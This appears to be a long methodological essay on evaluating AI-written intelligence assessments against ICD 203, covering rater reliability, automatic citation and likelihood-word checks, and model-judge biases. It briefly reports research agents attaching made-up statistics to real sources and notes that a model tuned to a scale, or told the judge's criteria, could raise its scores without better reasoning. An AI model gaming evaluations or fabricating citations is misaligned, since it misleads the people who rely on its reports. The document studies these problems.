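Each rater also gets the reports in a different random order. Raters may become harsher or more careless as they go, and an excellent report can make the next one look worse than it is. Varying the order spreads these effects across the reports.

The evaluator then averages the scores. The mean works for a total, but minimum requirements need more thought. If three raters give Logic a 1, a 2 and a 2, the mean is 1.67, and the report fails a minimum of 2 even though most raters passed it. The median is 2. I would be reluctant to let one eccentric rater sink a report, so

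 the median is the safer choice for minimums, as long as the evaluator settles on it before seeing any scores.

Raters should also write a sentence explaining each rating and cite the passage it is based on. These comments show whether two raters disagreed about a fact, which someone can check, or about what a rating level means, in which case the rating sheet needs revision.

### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

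In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) followed much of this procedure. They recruited 15 raters through a University of Melbourne mailing list. All had or were working toward a research degree in the arts or humanities, and all had experience marking essays. None had used the Rating Scale before.

The 64 reports came from tests of an online platform where people reason through problems together. The writers included members of the platform's team, junior analysts from an intelligence organization, and people recruited through Facebook advertisements. They worked on four invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it, so raters didn't have to consider whether a writer had missed a document somewhere else.

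Marcoci and colleagues made small changes to the scale's jargon and dropped Consistency because the problems had no earlier products to be consistent with. They scored seven standards from 0 to 3 and Accuracy from 0 to 2, then added up the ratings.

Training took two hours. The raters studied the scale and a sample problem, scored a sample report alone, and then agreed on a score in groups of three. The groups compared their results and settled their differences. They repeated this with two more reports, then scored a last one individually so the facilitator could check that they were applying the scale the same way. Every rater got the training, so the study can't show how much it helped. The raters then spent four supervised working days scoring the 64 reports. Each rater had the reports in a different order, and they weren't allowed to discuss them.

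The researchers measured agreement on the total scores with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports. The rest comes from some raters being harsher than others and from inconsistency. The researchers used a strict version that measures absolute agreement, so if one rater always gives three points less than another, the gap counts as disagreement even though both rank the reports in the same order.

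The ICC for a single rater was 0.366, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.268 to 0.495. Marcoci and colleagues used a convention that classes values under 0.40 as poor, 0.60 to 0.74 as good, and above 0.75 as excellent. The average of three raters reached 0.608, which is barely good, and the average of all fifteen reached 0.897. They concluded that grading needs at least three raters and that readers should treat a single assessor's evaluation with extreme caution.

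These figures are for total scores. On individual standards, a single rater's reliability was poor to fair. Averaging fifteen raters gave excellent reliability on every standard except Visual, but few evaluators can afford that many. An evaluator who gives a separate score for each standard, or rejects reports that fall below a minimum on Logic, can't assume that those scores are as reliable as the total.

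The researchers also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items on a test correlate. It averaged 0.606, which they call questionable. Accuracy and Visual correlated only weakly with the other standards. Removing Accuracy raised alpha to 0.64, removing Visual raised it to 0.66, and removing both raised it to 0.71, which counts as acceptable.

This is weaker evidence against the two standards than it looks. The researchers calculated alpha separately for each report, so the only variation was between raters. A high alpha would mean that a rater who was generous on Sourcing was also generous on Logic for the same report. That could happen because some raters are lenient, or because an overall impression affects every rating, so a high alpha would not show that the scoring sheet works well. Accuracy ratings may be only weakly related to the others because firm judgment and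 careful sourcing are different qualities.

### How many raters to use

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single rater:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average. With r = 0.366 and three raters, the formula gives 1.098 / 1.732, or 0.63. The other predictions are also close to the published figures:

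| Raters | Formula | Published ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.897 |

The match at fifteen raters doesn't test the Spearman-Brown formula, because the usual calculation derives the single-rater and fifteen-rater figures from the same data in a way that guarantees the formula will convert one into the other. The figures for smaller panels are more informative. For each panel size, Marcoci and colleagues calculated the reliability of the average rating for every possible panel, such as all 455 panels of three, and then averaged the results.

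The smaller panels all have reliabilities slightly below those the formula predicts, probably in large part because panels differ in r. Suppose half of the panels had an r of 0.2 and half had 0.5. With three raters, their averages would have reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.75, for a mean of 0.59. Applying the formula to the mean r of 0.35 gives 0.62, even though the formula holds for each group.

For three raters, the 95 percent interval across panels runs from 0.416 to 0.800, so an evaluator who recruits three people might get an excellent panel or one that is barely fair.

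The formula can also be solved for the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. With r = 0.366, it takes 3 raters to reach 0.60, 6 to reach 0.75 and 16 to reach 0.90. Because r is uncertain, the number needed for 0.75 ranges from 4 to 9 across r's confidence interval. Other raters and other reports will have a different r, so it is best to have everyone score the same pilot batch and calculate r from that. The pilot can't be very small; Marcoci and colleagues chose 64 reports and 15 raters to keep the confidence interval for the average no wider than 0.19.

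The Spearman-Brown formula holds only if raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. Raters who talk before they score don't make independent errors, so the formula can't tell us how reliable ODNI's agreed ratings are. Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether discussion would work better than averaging.

Raters can also share an error without talking to each other. If all fifteen give extra points to the better-written reports, the calculation counts those points as real differences in quality. Adding raters then makes the scores more reliable but doesn't remove the error.

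Fixing the rating sheet can be cheaper than hiring more raters. When the researchers dropped Visual from the total, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, nearly as high as the ICC for six raters with Visual included. By the formula, an ICC of 0.759 for three raters corresponds to an r of about 0.51 for a single rater. The raters were unsure how to apply Visual to these problems, and some may have penalized a missing chart where others saw no need for one. A task card that states whether Visual applies would remove that source of disagreement.

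### What the raters complained about

After the scoring, the raters filled in a questionnaire and took part in a three-hour focus group. The researchers sorted the raters' complaints into six themes. The most important for AI-written assessments is box-ticking, where raters using the scale had to give marks for the presence of a feature regardless of its quality. One rater said "it rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done this badly. Another pointed out that a rater who followed the scale exactly could give a rating of Good for very weak evidence, while one who cared more about quality might call it Poor.

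The raters also thought the scale was unfair to writers who tried harder. A report that stated a probability without explaining it could get a Fair, while one that tried to explain it and got the explanation wrong lost marks. Marcoci and colleagues worry that this could discourage analysts from taking appropriate risks. Similarly, tuning a model to score well on the scale could lead it to sometimes leave out difficult explanations.

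A third theme was logical consistency. One report scored very well for its clear message even though it didn't address the question. The scale also told raters to ignore writing style, but one rater, who worked as an editor, thought style was impossible to separate from clarity of argument.

The other complaints match van Gelder's objections. Raters couldn't tell neighboring levels apart, found several attributes packed into one standard, and didn't know how much each standard counted toward the total. Some had their own ideas about the weights, which may have affected their ratings.

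The focus group shows what raters noticed, but the study didn't measure how many points box-ticking added. Still, people wrote all of these reports, and the raters were experienced markers who had just spent four days with the scale. When asked how well it helped them separate the quality of reasoning from the quality of writing, 8 of the 14 who answered chose "fairly useful", 4 "somewhat useful" and 2 "only slightly useful". Good agreement among such raters doesn't show that they agreed about the reasoning.

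### Expert ratings of AI-written reports

No published trial seems to have had people score AI-written assessments on the ICD 203 standards, though agencies may have run some internally. The closest is the READIT experiment by Salehi and colleagues, but its analysts wrote the reports themselves and rated a software tool. In other studies, people rated AI-written reports, but on different criteria.

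An early study with human raters, *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023), describes a system that collects news articles about a crisis, generates questions an analyst might ask, and answers each with a short summary and citations. Ten military intelligence analysts tried the system. All agreed that it would help in writing situation reports, and eight agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. But in an automatic check, the cited passages fully supported only about 69 percent of the sentences. The analysts gave their impressions after exploring the system, which is very different from checking each claim.

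Students with experience in language processing, not analysts, gave the text its numerical ratings. Three of them scored each summary from 1 to 5, on 50 questions. SmartBook averaged 4.56 for coherence, 4.23 for relevance and 4.17 for usefulness, ahead of two other automatic methods. It wasn't compared with human-written summaries, so the scores can't show whether it came close to an analyst's work.

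One analyst with ten years of experience then edited 94 of the summaries to meet professional standards, which gave a more useful account of what was wrong. The analyst left 15 percent unchanged, and added a lot to the rest while deleting very little. More than half of the summaries were incomplete, but very few were incoherent. For example, to a summary about Russia's use of "kamikaze" drones, the analyst added that the drones were cheap enough to use in large numbers and that some observers thought Moscow might be running out of long-range missiles. A rater could easily have found the original clear and relevant without noticing that the most interesting inference was missing.

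In *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (2025), two experts rated AI-written situation reports for peacebuilding. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.54 for reports from a GPT model and 0.57 for those from a LLaMA model. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so these values show moderate agreement. Kappa can't be compared directly with an ICC.

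On the questionnaire's yes-or-no questions about relevance and completeness, the experts gave the LLaMA reports 64 percent of the possible points and the GPT reports 62 percent. But when they had to choose between reports, they preferred the GPT reports 76 percent of the time. The yes-or-no questions didn't capture the reason for this preference, which might have been better analysis or merely better prose, so an evaluator who uses a forced choice should ask raters to explain their choices.

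Evidence on complete reports is scarce. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, the July 2026 survey of 74 studies, finds only one that evaluated automated report writing. That proportion means little, because the 74 were hand-picked and include 14 papers on unrelated subjects such as surgery and drug discovery. The survey also calls the field's human evaluations underpowered, citing two studies with ten participants each and another that used three social media posts. This criticism is fair, although the conventional minimum of 30 that the survey applies is too crude for this purpose, because the number of reports matters as well as the number of raters.

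The survey credits *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers. Four language models wrote about cyberattacks described in 412 articles, explaining who was responsible and how each attack happened. The survey says experts judged the drafting, and the paper also mentions "expert judges" at one point, but its description of the setup says a language model gave the scores. Human experts reviewed the model's judgments on about 100 articles, and after two rounds of revision the agreement rate was above 95 percent. People who review a verdict may accept one they wouldn't have reached on their own, so the agreement rate doesn't show what scores the experts would have given independently.

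The published scores may also contain a copying error. For the accounts of who was responsible, two different models have averages within 0.001 of each other on all six criteria, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The experts' comments are more helpful than the scores. The experts repeatedly found the models' text accurate but lacking detail. One model gave only a hacking group's name and affiliations in a single sentence, where the experts expected a paragraph on its history, usual targets and methods. Like SmartBook's editor, they noticed missing information, which a rater who has only the text can easily overlook.

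### When a model wrote the reports

The figures from *Better Together* may not carry over to AI-written reports, partly because an ICC depends on how much the reports differ as well as on how careful the raters are. Marcoci and colleagues note that it falls when reports are similar. The reports in their study varied widely in quality. Users of the platform had rated 40 of them, and the ratings ran from 10 to 85 out of 100.

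Suppose, for example, that the true totals of a set of reports have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a single rater's errors have a variance of 7. The ICC is 4 / (4 + 7), or 0.36. If a model writes all the reports and the standard deviation of their true totals is only 1 point, the ICC falls to 1 / (1 + 7), or 0.125, although the raters are as careful as before. Reaching an ICC of 0.60 would then take the average score of 11 raters instead of 3.

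The idea that AI-written reports are more uniform is a conjecture. The SmartBook study provides slight evidence for it, as the three automatic methods differed by only 0.17 points on coherence but by about 0.4 on relevance and usefulness. But Chen and colleagues report clarity scores from 2.0 to 4.8 for different models on the same task. Reports from one model may be similarly polished and still vary a lot in how sound they are.

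Adding some terrible reports to the sample would raise the ICC without making raters any better at telling two decent AI-written reports apart. An evaluator should therefore publish the spread of the scores and the typical size of raters' errors alongside the ICC.

Fluent writing may also raise every score. This too is a conjecture, though the complaints about box-ticking make it plausible. In an experiment described in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, ten professional threat hunters judged fake threat reports to be true about as often as real ones. The fakes came from GPT-2, a model far weaker than current ones. This shows that convincing text can fool experts, but not that its fluency was the cause. Testing that would require experiments that vary form and substance separately.

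If fluency raised every AI-written report's score by the same amount, it wouldn't change their ranking. But it would still help weak reports reach a minimum score, and would distort any comparison with human analysts. Averaging the raters' scores can't remove the effect, because all the raters would share it. A better defense is to give raters the sources and have them check specific claims before they assign any rating.

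Human raters score reports much more slowly than a model can write them. In *Better Together*, each rater scored 16 reports a day. At that rate, each of three raters would need more than 60 working days to score a thousand reports, which a model could write in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues had more than 3,000 short texts to score, which probably explains why they used a model judge.

Evaluators who use only human raters have to take a random sample of reports. They need several raters on a report to decide whether that report is fit to send. To estimate how well a model writes on average, they should usually have fewer raters per report and more reports. With the variances from the example above (4 for the reports, 7 for the errors), 60 ratings give an average with a standard error of 0.56 points if they are spread over 20 reports, and 0.43 points if each rating is of a different report.

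Each rater should score an equal share of reports from every model. Otherwise, a model could score higher just because its reports went to more lenient raters. Some reports still need several raters so that inter-rater reliability can be calculated.

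## Checking claims, sources and likelihood words automatically

Parts of ICD 203 can be checked without an expert rater. A program can check whether a product uses the permitted likelihood words, and a language model can compare a sentence with the document it cites. These checks are practical to run on every product, but they cover only parts of Sourcing, Uncertainty and Distinguishing. Those that use a language model also make too many mistakes to determine a grade, so they are best used to show human raters where to look first.

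### Matching claims to sources

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a companion directive to ICD 203, sets rules that a program can check. It requires a numbered note wherever the text cites a source directly or a judgment, alternative or confidence level depends on a source. Each note must give the originator, a date, and an identifier that leads to the document. Either the text or the note must also describe the source's quality.

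The next step is to confirm that the document exists. If the evaluator has a log of what the model retrieved, a program only has to look up the document's identifier in it. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, use such a log to discard any web address that the system cited but never opened. Asking a language model whether a reference is genuine is unreliable. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models judged 100 references, half of them invalid, and were right only 38 percent of the time on average, which is worse than chance, even with online search switched on.

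The checker then splits the text into claims, because a source may support only half of a sentence. "The minister resigned and the army closed the road" contains two claims. A claim such as "He resigned" can't be checked without the sentence that says who he is, and a careless split can drop a qualification such as "according to the opposition". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) therefore tests whether each extracted claim follows from the sentence it came from. It uses a general language model with written instructions, because an off-the-shelf model built for this kind of test had significant limitations.

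The main test is entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. *Verify with Caution* (2025) defines a checker A that returns 1 if a document d fully supports all the information in a claim c, and 0 otherwise. Some checkers can't read a long document at once, so they divide it into chunks d₁, d₂ and so on, and keep the best result:

A(d, c) = max over k of A(dₖ, c)

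With long intelligence reports, this method can reject claims that the document as a whole supports. If a claim combines a date on page 2 with a figure on page 40, for example, no single chunk supports all of it, so the checker rejects it.

Citation recall and citation precision summarize the results. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) defines recall as the share of claims that their citations fully support, and precision as the share of citations that at least partly support the claim they are attached to. The checker reads all of a claim's sources together to measure recall, since each may support part of the claim, and reads each source alone to measure precision. A product that makes ten claims and cites sources for only two could have perfect precision and a recall of 20 percent.

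No source should entail a judgment such as "the government is likely to close the port", because the sentence would then be reported information and not the analyst's conclusion. The checker can only test the facts offered in support of a judgment, so the judgments must be labelled before it runs.

### Finding likelihood words

ICD 203's table has fourteen likelihood terms in two sets, and a program can search for all of them. It should look for the longest terms first, or it will find "likely" inside "very likely" and "unlikely". It can then flag any product that uses terms from both sets without the required disclaimer. If the product also gives a numerical probability, the program can check that it falls within the term's range.

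The search will produce some false alarms. "Remote" can describe a village as well as a probability, and "probable cause" is a legal term. If a product quotes a foreign minister who calls an attack "likely", the estimate is the minister's, not the analyst's. The search also misses "could", "may" and "we cannot rule out", which imply that something is possible without indicating how likely it is. A second search for such phrases can flag those sentences for a rater.

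To check the rule on confidence, the program flags every sentence that contains both a likelihood term and a confidence level such as "high confidence". It should search for the level and not just the word "confidence", because "investor confidence is likely to fall" doesn't break the rule. It should also search for variants such as "we are highly confident".

### Labeling sentences

To check Distinguishing, a language model labels each sentence as reported information, an assumption or a judgment. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. A sentence that mixes these types, such as a judgment followed by "because" and a fact, needs a label for each part.

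A second step compares the label with the wording. Reported information should have a citation or name its source, a judgment should have a phrase like "we judge", and an assumption should be identified as one. The check is circular if the model relies on those phrases to choose the label. One remedy is to remove them before labeling and put them back for the comparison.

Assumptions are probably the hardest to label. "The minister controls the port police" is reported information if it comes from a source, and an assumption if the analyst supplied it to make the argument work. The labeler therefore needs to see the whole product and its sources rather than one sentence at a time. The evaluator should label a sample by hand and calculate a separate error rate for each label, since a labeler that never finds an assumption can still label most sentences correctly.

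### Five sentences through three checks

Suppose a model writes this paragraph in March:

| No. | Sentence | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The port authority stopped selling berths on March 3. | Port authority notice; encyclopedia article |
| 2 | The government has moved its grain shipments, a third of the port's traffic, to another harbor. | Shipping schedule |
| 3 | We judge that the government is likely to close the port this month, because the interior minister has signed a closure order. | Newspaper article |
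| 4 | We have moderate confidence that a closure to foreign ships only is improbable. | None |
| 5 | The navy will turn back any ship that arrives after the closure. | None |

For this example, a sentence passes Sourcing if its citations fully support its facts, and a judgment also has to give a source or a reason. Uncertainty applies only to judgments. The results are:

| Sentence | Sourcing | Uncertainty | Distinguishing |
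|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Nothing to check | Pass |
| 2 | Fail | Nothing to check | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Passed | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 5 |

The paragraph passes 7 of 13 tests. Sentence 2 fails because the schedule shows that the shipments moved but doesn't give their share of the traffic. Sentence 4 has no source or reason, combines a confidence level with a likelihood, and uses "improbable" where sentence 3 used a term from the other set. Sentence 5 is a prediction written as a fact. It has no likelihood term, so a word search alone would miss it. The program can flag the missing term only after the labeler has marked the sentence as a judgment.

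Citation precision is 3 out of 4, because the encyclopedia article only describes the port. Citation recall depends on what the evaluator counts, so a published recall figure means little unless the counting rule is given with it. Sentences 1 to 3 contain four factual claims, and the sources support three of them, so recall by claim is 3 out of 4. Recall by whole sentence is 2 out of 3. It falls to 2 out of 5 if the evaluator also counts sentences 4 and 5, reasoning that they should have cited something.

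Sentence 3 is the only one that passes all three checks, and it may be the most misleading. Suppose the newspaper belongs to the company that runs the rival harbor and has already printed two false reports of a closure. Sentence 3 would still pass, because the article is real, it contains the words attributed to it, and the judgment is properly marked. Under ICD 203, analysts should describe a source's motives and possible bias, but a program that checks for a source description would accept "a national daily newspaper".

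Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in *Verified Misguidance*. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange and assessed 761,495 citations. A language model sorted the questions by subject and the sources by type, and the researchers used an expert-validated table to score how suitable each type of source was for each subject. For example, a personal blog may be suitable for a cooking question but not a medical one. By this measure, 27.1 percent of the citations came from unsuitable sources. In 19.8 percent, the unsuitable source was the only fault, so checking the answer against the source would not have revealed a problem.

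The models that represented their sources faithfully often did not choose good sources. Only 8.0 percent of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3 percent misrepresented what the source said. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1 and 12.3 percent. An evaluator who checked only whether sources supported the claims would therefore prefer Claude Haiku, even though it chose worse sources.

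Sorting sources by type still wouldn't catch the newspaper in the example, since newspapers are normally suitable for political news. Catching it takes a record of each source's past reliability, or a rater who knows the country. An evaluator can also plant an unreliable document and see whether the product adopts its false conclusion. A model can do this check once the evaluator knows which false conclusion to look for. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a model judge and human reviewers agreed on whether a report had adopted a particular false conclusion in 99.7 percent of 300 reports.

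### How well citations hold up in long reports

Research agents search the web, often using several cooperating models, and write long reports with citations. In *ReportBench* (2025), 79 percent of the cited statements in reports from OpenAI's Deep Research matched their sources, compared with 73 percent for Google's equivalent. On *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's agent to 94 percent for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

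Later studies found lower figures. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims that cited them. A rater who clicks a few links and skims the pages would therefore think the citations were more reliable than they are.

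When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited sources supported fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Some of the failures may come from the method, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the source may have been cited for only some of them.

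Hirsch and colleagues studied where errors arose in three open-source research agents, whose citation recall was 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 percent. They distinguished invented content from three kinds of citation fault, in which the text relies on uncited material, has no citation, or leaves out a source it needed. Invented content accounted for about 31 percent of the errors in final reports from the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, and 95 percent in those from the worst, TrajectoryKit, which often attached a precise but made-up statistic to a real source.

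A failed citation check doesn't show that a claim is false. In AI-Q's reports the usual problem was a lost or incomplete citation, which an editor could repair. The rater should record citation errors separately from false claims, because an invented number does more harm to someone acting on the report than a missing citation does.

### How often the checks are wrong

Most of these figures come from checks by a language model, so they include its mistakes. Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers assess 80 claims from AI-written scientific reports. The model's ratings matched theirs 69 percent of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75 percent of the time on whether an individual citation supported it. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model rated a claim fully supported and the researcher didn't. If the rest went the other way, the model overstated citation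 recall, the share of claims fully supported by their citations, by about 22 percentage points (31 percent of the claims, multiplied by the difference between 85 and 15 percent).

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o gave the same label as human judges 56 percent of the time, and most disagreements involved partial support. Another person who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge. Some of the judges hadn't read the passages carefully. Agreement rose to 72 percent when judges edited the model's labels instead of starting from scratch, but that could be because they deferred to the model.

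Treating partial support as no support removes the middle category. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) does this, and its model judge and human annotators agreed exactly on 81 percent of 200 statements. The drawback is that a claim with one wrong detail counts the same as one that is entirely made up.

Short evidence seems to help as well. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had models back clinical claims with verbatim quotes. Its checker agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.81 and 0.86, against 0.85 between the humans). The quotes fully supported only 34 to 79 percent of the claims, depending on the model, but a program can confirm that a quote appears word for word in its source. Short evidence also helps people check claims faster. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), readers took 9 seconds to verify a claim linked to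 a short passage, compared with 31 seconds for a baseline system's ordinary citations.

A checker's accuracy can be misleading when most citations are real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a checker that correctly classified 96 percent of 50 citations. But 88 percent of those citations were real, so a program that called every citation real would have scored 88 percent. On a second sample with many more fakes, the checker caught 78 percent of the fakes, and 78 percent of the citations it flagged were fake.

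The opposite problem arises when the test sample contains unusually many bad claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), the two stronger checkers missed at most one of the 46 claims that an annotator found unsupported, and wrongly flagged 3 to 5 of the 55 supported ones. These results are excellent, although the checkers agreed less well with a second annotator. But if a product had 100 claims, 5 of them unsupported, a checker with the same error rates would catch nearly all 5 and also flag 5 to 9 supported claims, so at least half of its flags would be wrong.

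In *GANDR* (2026), an automatic checker for legal answers caught 87.5 percent of the claims that law-trained annotators questioned, and 80 percent of its flags were correct. A checker like this would save a reviewer a lot of reading, but it would miss some problems and flag some sound claims. Wrong flags are acceptable if a person reads the flagged passages, but unfair if each flag lowers the grade. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) likewise concludes that automatic evaluators are useful for triage, but that high-stakes judgments about whether a source supports a claim need people with a rubric.

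### A bibliography is not attribution

An October 2026 article in SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, describes AI-written threat assessments that look finished but don't show which source supports which sentence. A reviewer could ask a human analyst how they had graded a source or why they had rejected another explanation. A generated assessment reads the same but has no analyst to ask. The article argues that a list of sources at the end doesn't make up for this, because it doesn't connect the sources to particular judgments.

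The article proposes that every generated product include three fields:

- The source of each claim, with the grade that source had when the product was written.
- The basis for each confidence level, including the type of evidence, how complete it is, and the gap or factor that matters most.
- A marker that separates what the system retrieved from what it inferred.

ODNI's rules already support the article's point about bibliographies. They require a note wherever a judgment depends on a source and forbid background references added solely to show how much research was done. A product with only a bibliography therefore breaks the rules, and a program can easily detect that.

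As with the search log, a field that software fills in is stronger evidence than one the model writes. Model-written fields need checking like the rest of the text. For example, if a field lists "two independent sources" but both articles repeat the same wire story, they are a poor basis for high confidence. Even an accurate source field doesn't show that the source led the model to its conclusion.

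The article also considers a log of the alternatives that the system rejected, but leaves it out of the minimum requirements. It concedes that readers can't verify such a log, because they can't tell from it whether these were the right alternatives or whether the system weighed them honestly. The producer still has a duty to keep the log, and auditors can examine it. An auditor with a separate list of plausible alternatives can at least see which ones the log omits.

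### Summaries of retrieved documents

Air University published a question about ICD 203 compliance from the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing. The staff are concerned about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model summarizes them. The attraction is a quick summary of everything the intelligence agencies know about a subject. But the staff point out that the same input can produce different outputs, that the model may make up sources, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

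Citations are easier to check when the model uses retrieval, because the evaluator can keep a complete list of the documents the model received. Any citation that isn't on the list is invented or mistaken. Citation recall measures how much of the summary the reader can trace to a source. To test stability, the evaluator can run the same request ten times, split each summary into claims, and count how many claims appear every time. A person needs to review any judgment that changes from "likely" to "unlikely" on the same documents.

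Hirsch and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is greatest where the system combines documents. Components that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the samples tested, while one that summarized all the documents from a search made them in 62 percent. When the researchers gave AI-Q's final writer short extracts instead of another model's notes, citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. The improvement in recall is uncertain because its standard errors are about 4 points.

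None of these checks can establish that a summary is objective, because every sentence can be accurate even if the summary omits the one report that contradicts its conclusion. Such an omission doesn't lower citation recall, which covers only the claims the summary makes. To find omissions, the evaluator can split the retrieved documents into claims and look for those missing from the summary. Most will be missing for good reason, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which omissions matter.

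## Scoring with a model judge

Automatic checks can't tell whether a report weighed the right alternatives, argued soundly or drew out what matters to its reader. A model judge can try to assess these things for a few cents per report, but it makes errors, and scoring the same report repeatedly doesn't remove all of them. The evaluator therefore has to test the judge against human raters on each standard it scores.

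### Ariadne's design

Ariadne is a software project in which an AI agent writes analytic notes. In June 2026 its developers recorded how they would score the notes against ICD 203 and which options they had rejected. The design comes from one small project and has not been validated, but it covers most of the choices an evaluator faces.

Programs check Sourcing, Uncertainty and Distinguishing. Another test checks whether the agent followed planted evidence to the answer or guessed. A Claude model then scores Alternatives, Logic, Relevance and Accuracy, which the developers thought no program could check. The design doesn't cover Consistency or Visual.

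The judge scores one standard per call. It receives a description of each level from 1 to 5, writes its reason, and then gives a score in a fixed format. It is instructed to score quality, not length. The software takes the unweighted mean of the four scores. By default this result is for information only, but users can set a minimum score and have the software fail notes below it.

High scores on other criteria can hide a 1 for Logic in the mean, a defect that van Gelder found in any sum of ratings. The developers keep the separate scores and reasons, so a reader who checks them can still find the problem. The scores also can't substitute for ODNI's ratings, because the scale has five levels instead of four and Accuracy means something different.

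The developers call the result "directional" because they had no human-scored notes to calibrate the judge against. They advise using the scores to compare notes over time, not as absolute measures of quality. Comparisons over time can also mislead, because the developers expect scores to rise if they tell the agent which four standards the judge will apply, and that could happen even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

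### One report or two, one standard or several

A judge can score one report at a time or choose the better of two. Ariadne's developers rejected pairwise comparison because they wanted to measure each note against a fixed standard. Comparing 20 reports in pairs also takes 380 calls per standard, while scoring them singly takes 20. The reports make 190 pairs, and the judge should see each pair in both orders because some judges favor whichever report comes first. If the verdict changes with the order, the evaluator should record a tie.

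The developers also rejected a single prompt asking for an overall grade from 1 to 10, since a low grade would not show what was wrong with the assessment. A compromise is to ask for scores on all the standards in one call, which is cheaper, but the order of the standards can affect the scores.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six open-weight models. The models scored short stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, all from 1 to 5, with the criteria in varying order. A criterion's position made a statistically significant difference to its score in 58 of 60 combinations of model, text type and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the model and the texts. The largest gap for any criterion was 0.80 points, which could easily decide whether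 a report reaches a minimum score.

The judges in this experiment had to give scores without explanations, so the effect might be smaller for a judge that explains each score. Scoring one standard per call avoids the problem but takes four calls instead of one. A good overall impression can still raise every score, because the judge reads the whole report each time.

### Levels, reasons and sources

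Written descriptions of the levels define what a 3 means, but the judge has to pick one description from a list, as in a multiple-choice test, and may favor certain positions. Xu and colleagues tested for this bias by reordering the levels so that each appeared equally often in each position. A judge without this bias would choose each of the five positions 20 percent of the time.

On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4 percent of the time and the first only 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place more often, 27.8 percent of the time compared with 16.8 percent for the last. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. An evaluator therefore has to test the particular model instead of applying a standard correction.

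The researchers tried several remedies. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and asking it to check the text step by step reduced the bias by only 8 percent. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, cut the bias by about a third. The most reliable remedy was to score each text several times with the levels in different orders and average the scores. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

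In 8 of 12 combinations of model and text type, averaging over ten orders to remove the bias brought scores closer to those of human raters than repeating the usual order ten times. These were mostly combinations with strongly biased models, and averaging was never significantly worse. When each prompt had four competing texts, switching from the repeated order to the average changed the top-scoring text on 15 to 41 percent of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, because repeating one order tends to give whole-number scores and averaging over orders gives fractions.

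Ariadne's developers list this study among their sources but don't mention shuffling the levels. The study gives some support to their choice of five levels, since for five of the six models the bias was lowest with three or five levels and highest with two or nine. The researchers didn't test four levels, the number ODNI uses. The study's result for two levels isn't a strong argument against yes-or-no questions, because choosing between two descriptions of quality is harder than confirming that a product names an indicator.

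A judge should give its reason before its score. A language model writes its answer in sequence, so a reason written after the score can't affect it and may only justify it. But giving the reason first doesn't guarantee a fair score. Xu and colleagues had their judges write feedback first in the tests of level order, and the bias still appeared. The reason is more useful if the judge has to quote the passage it relies on, because a program can then confirm that the quotation is in the report and a person can decide whether it supports the score. These checks don't show whether the stated reason produced the score.

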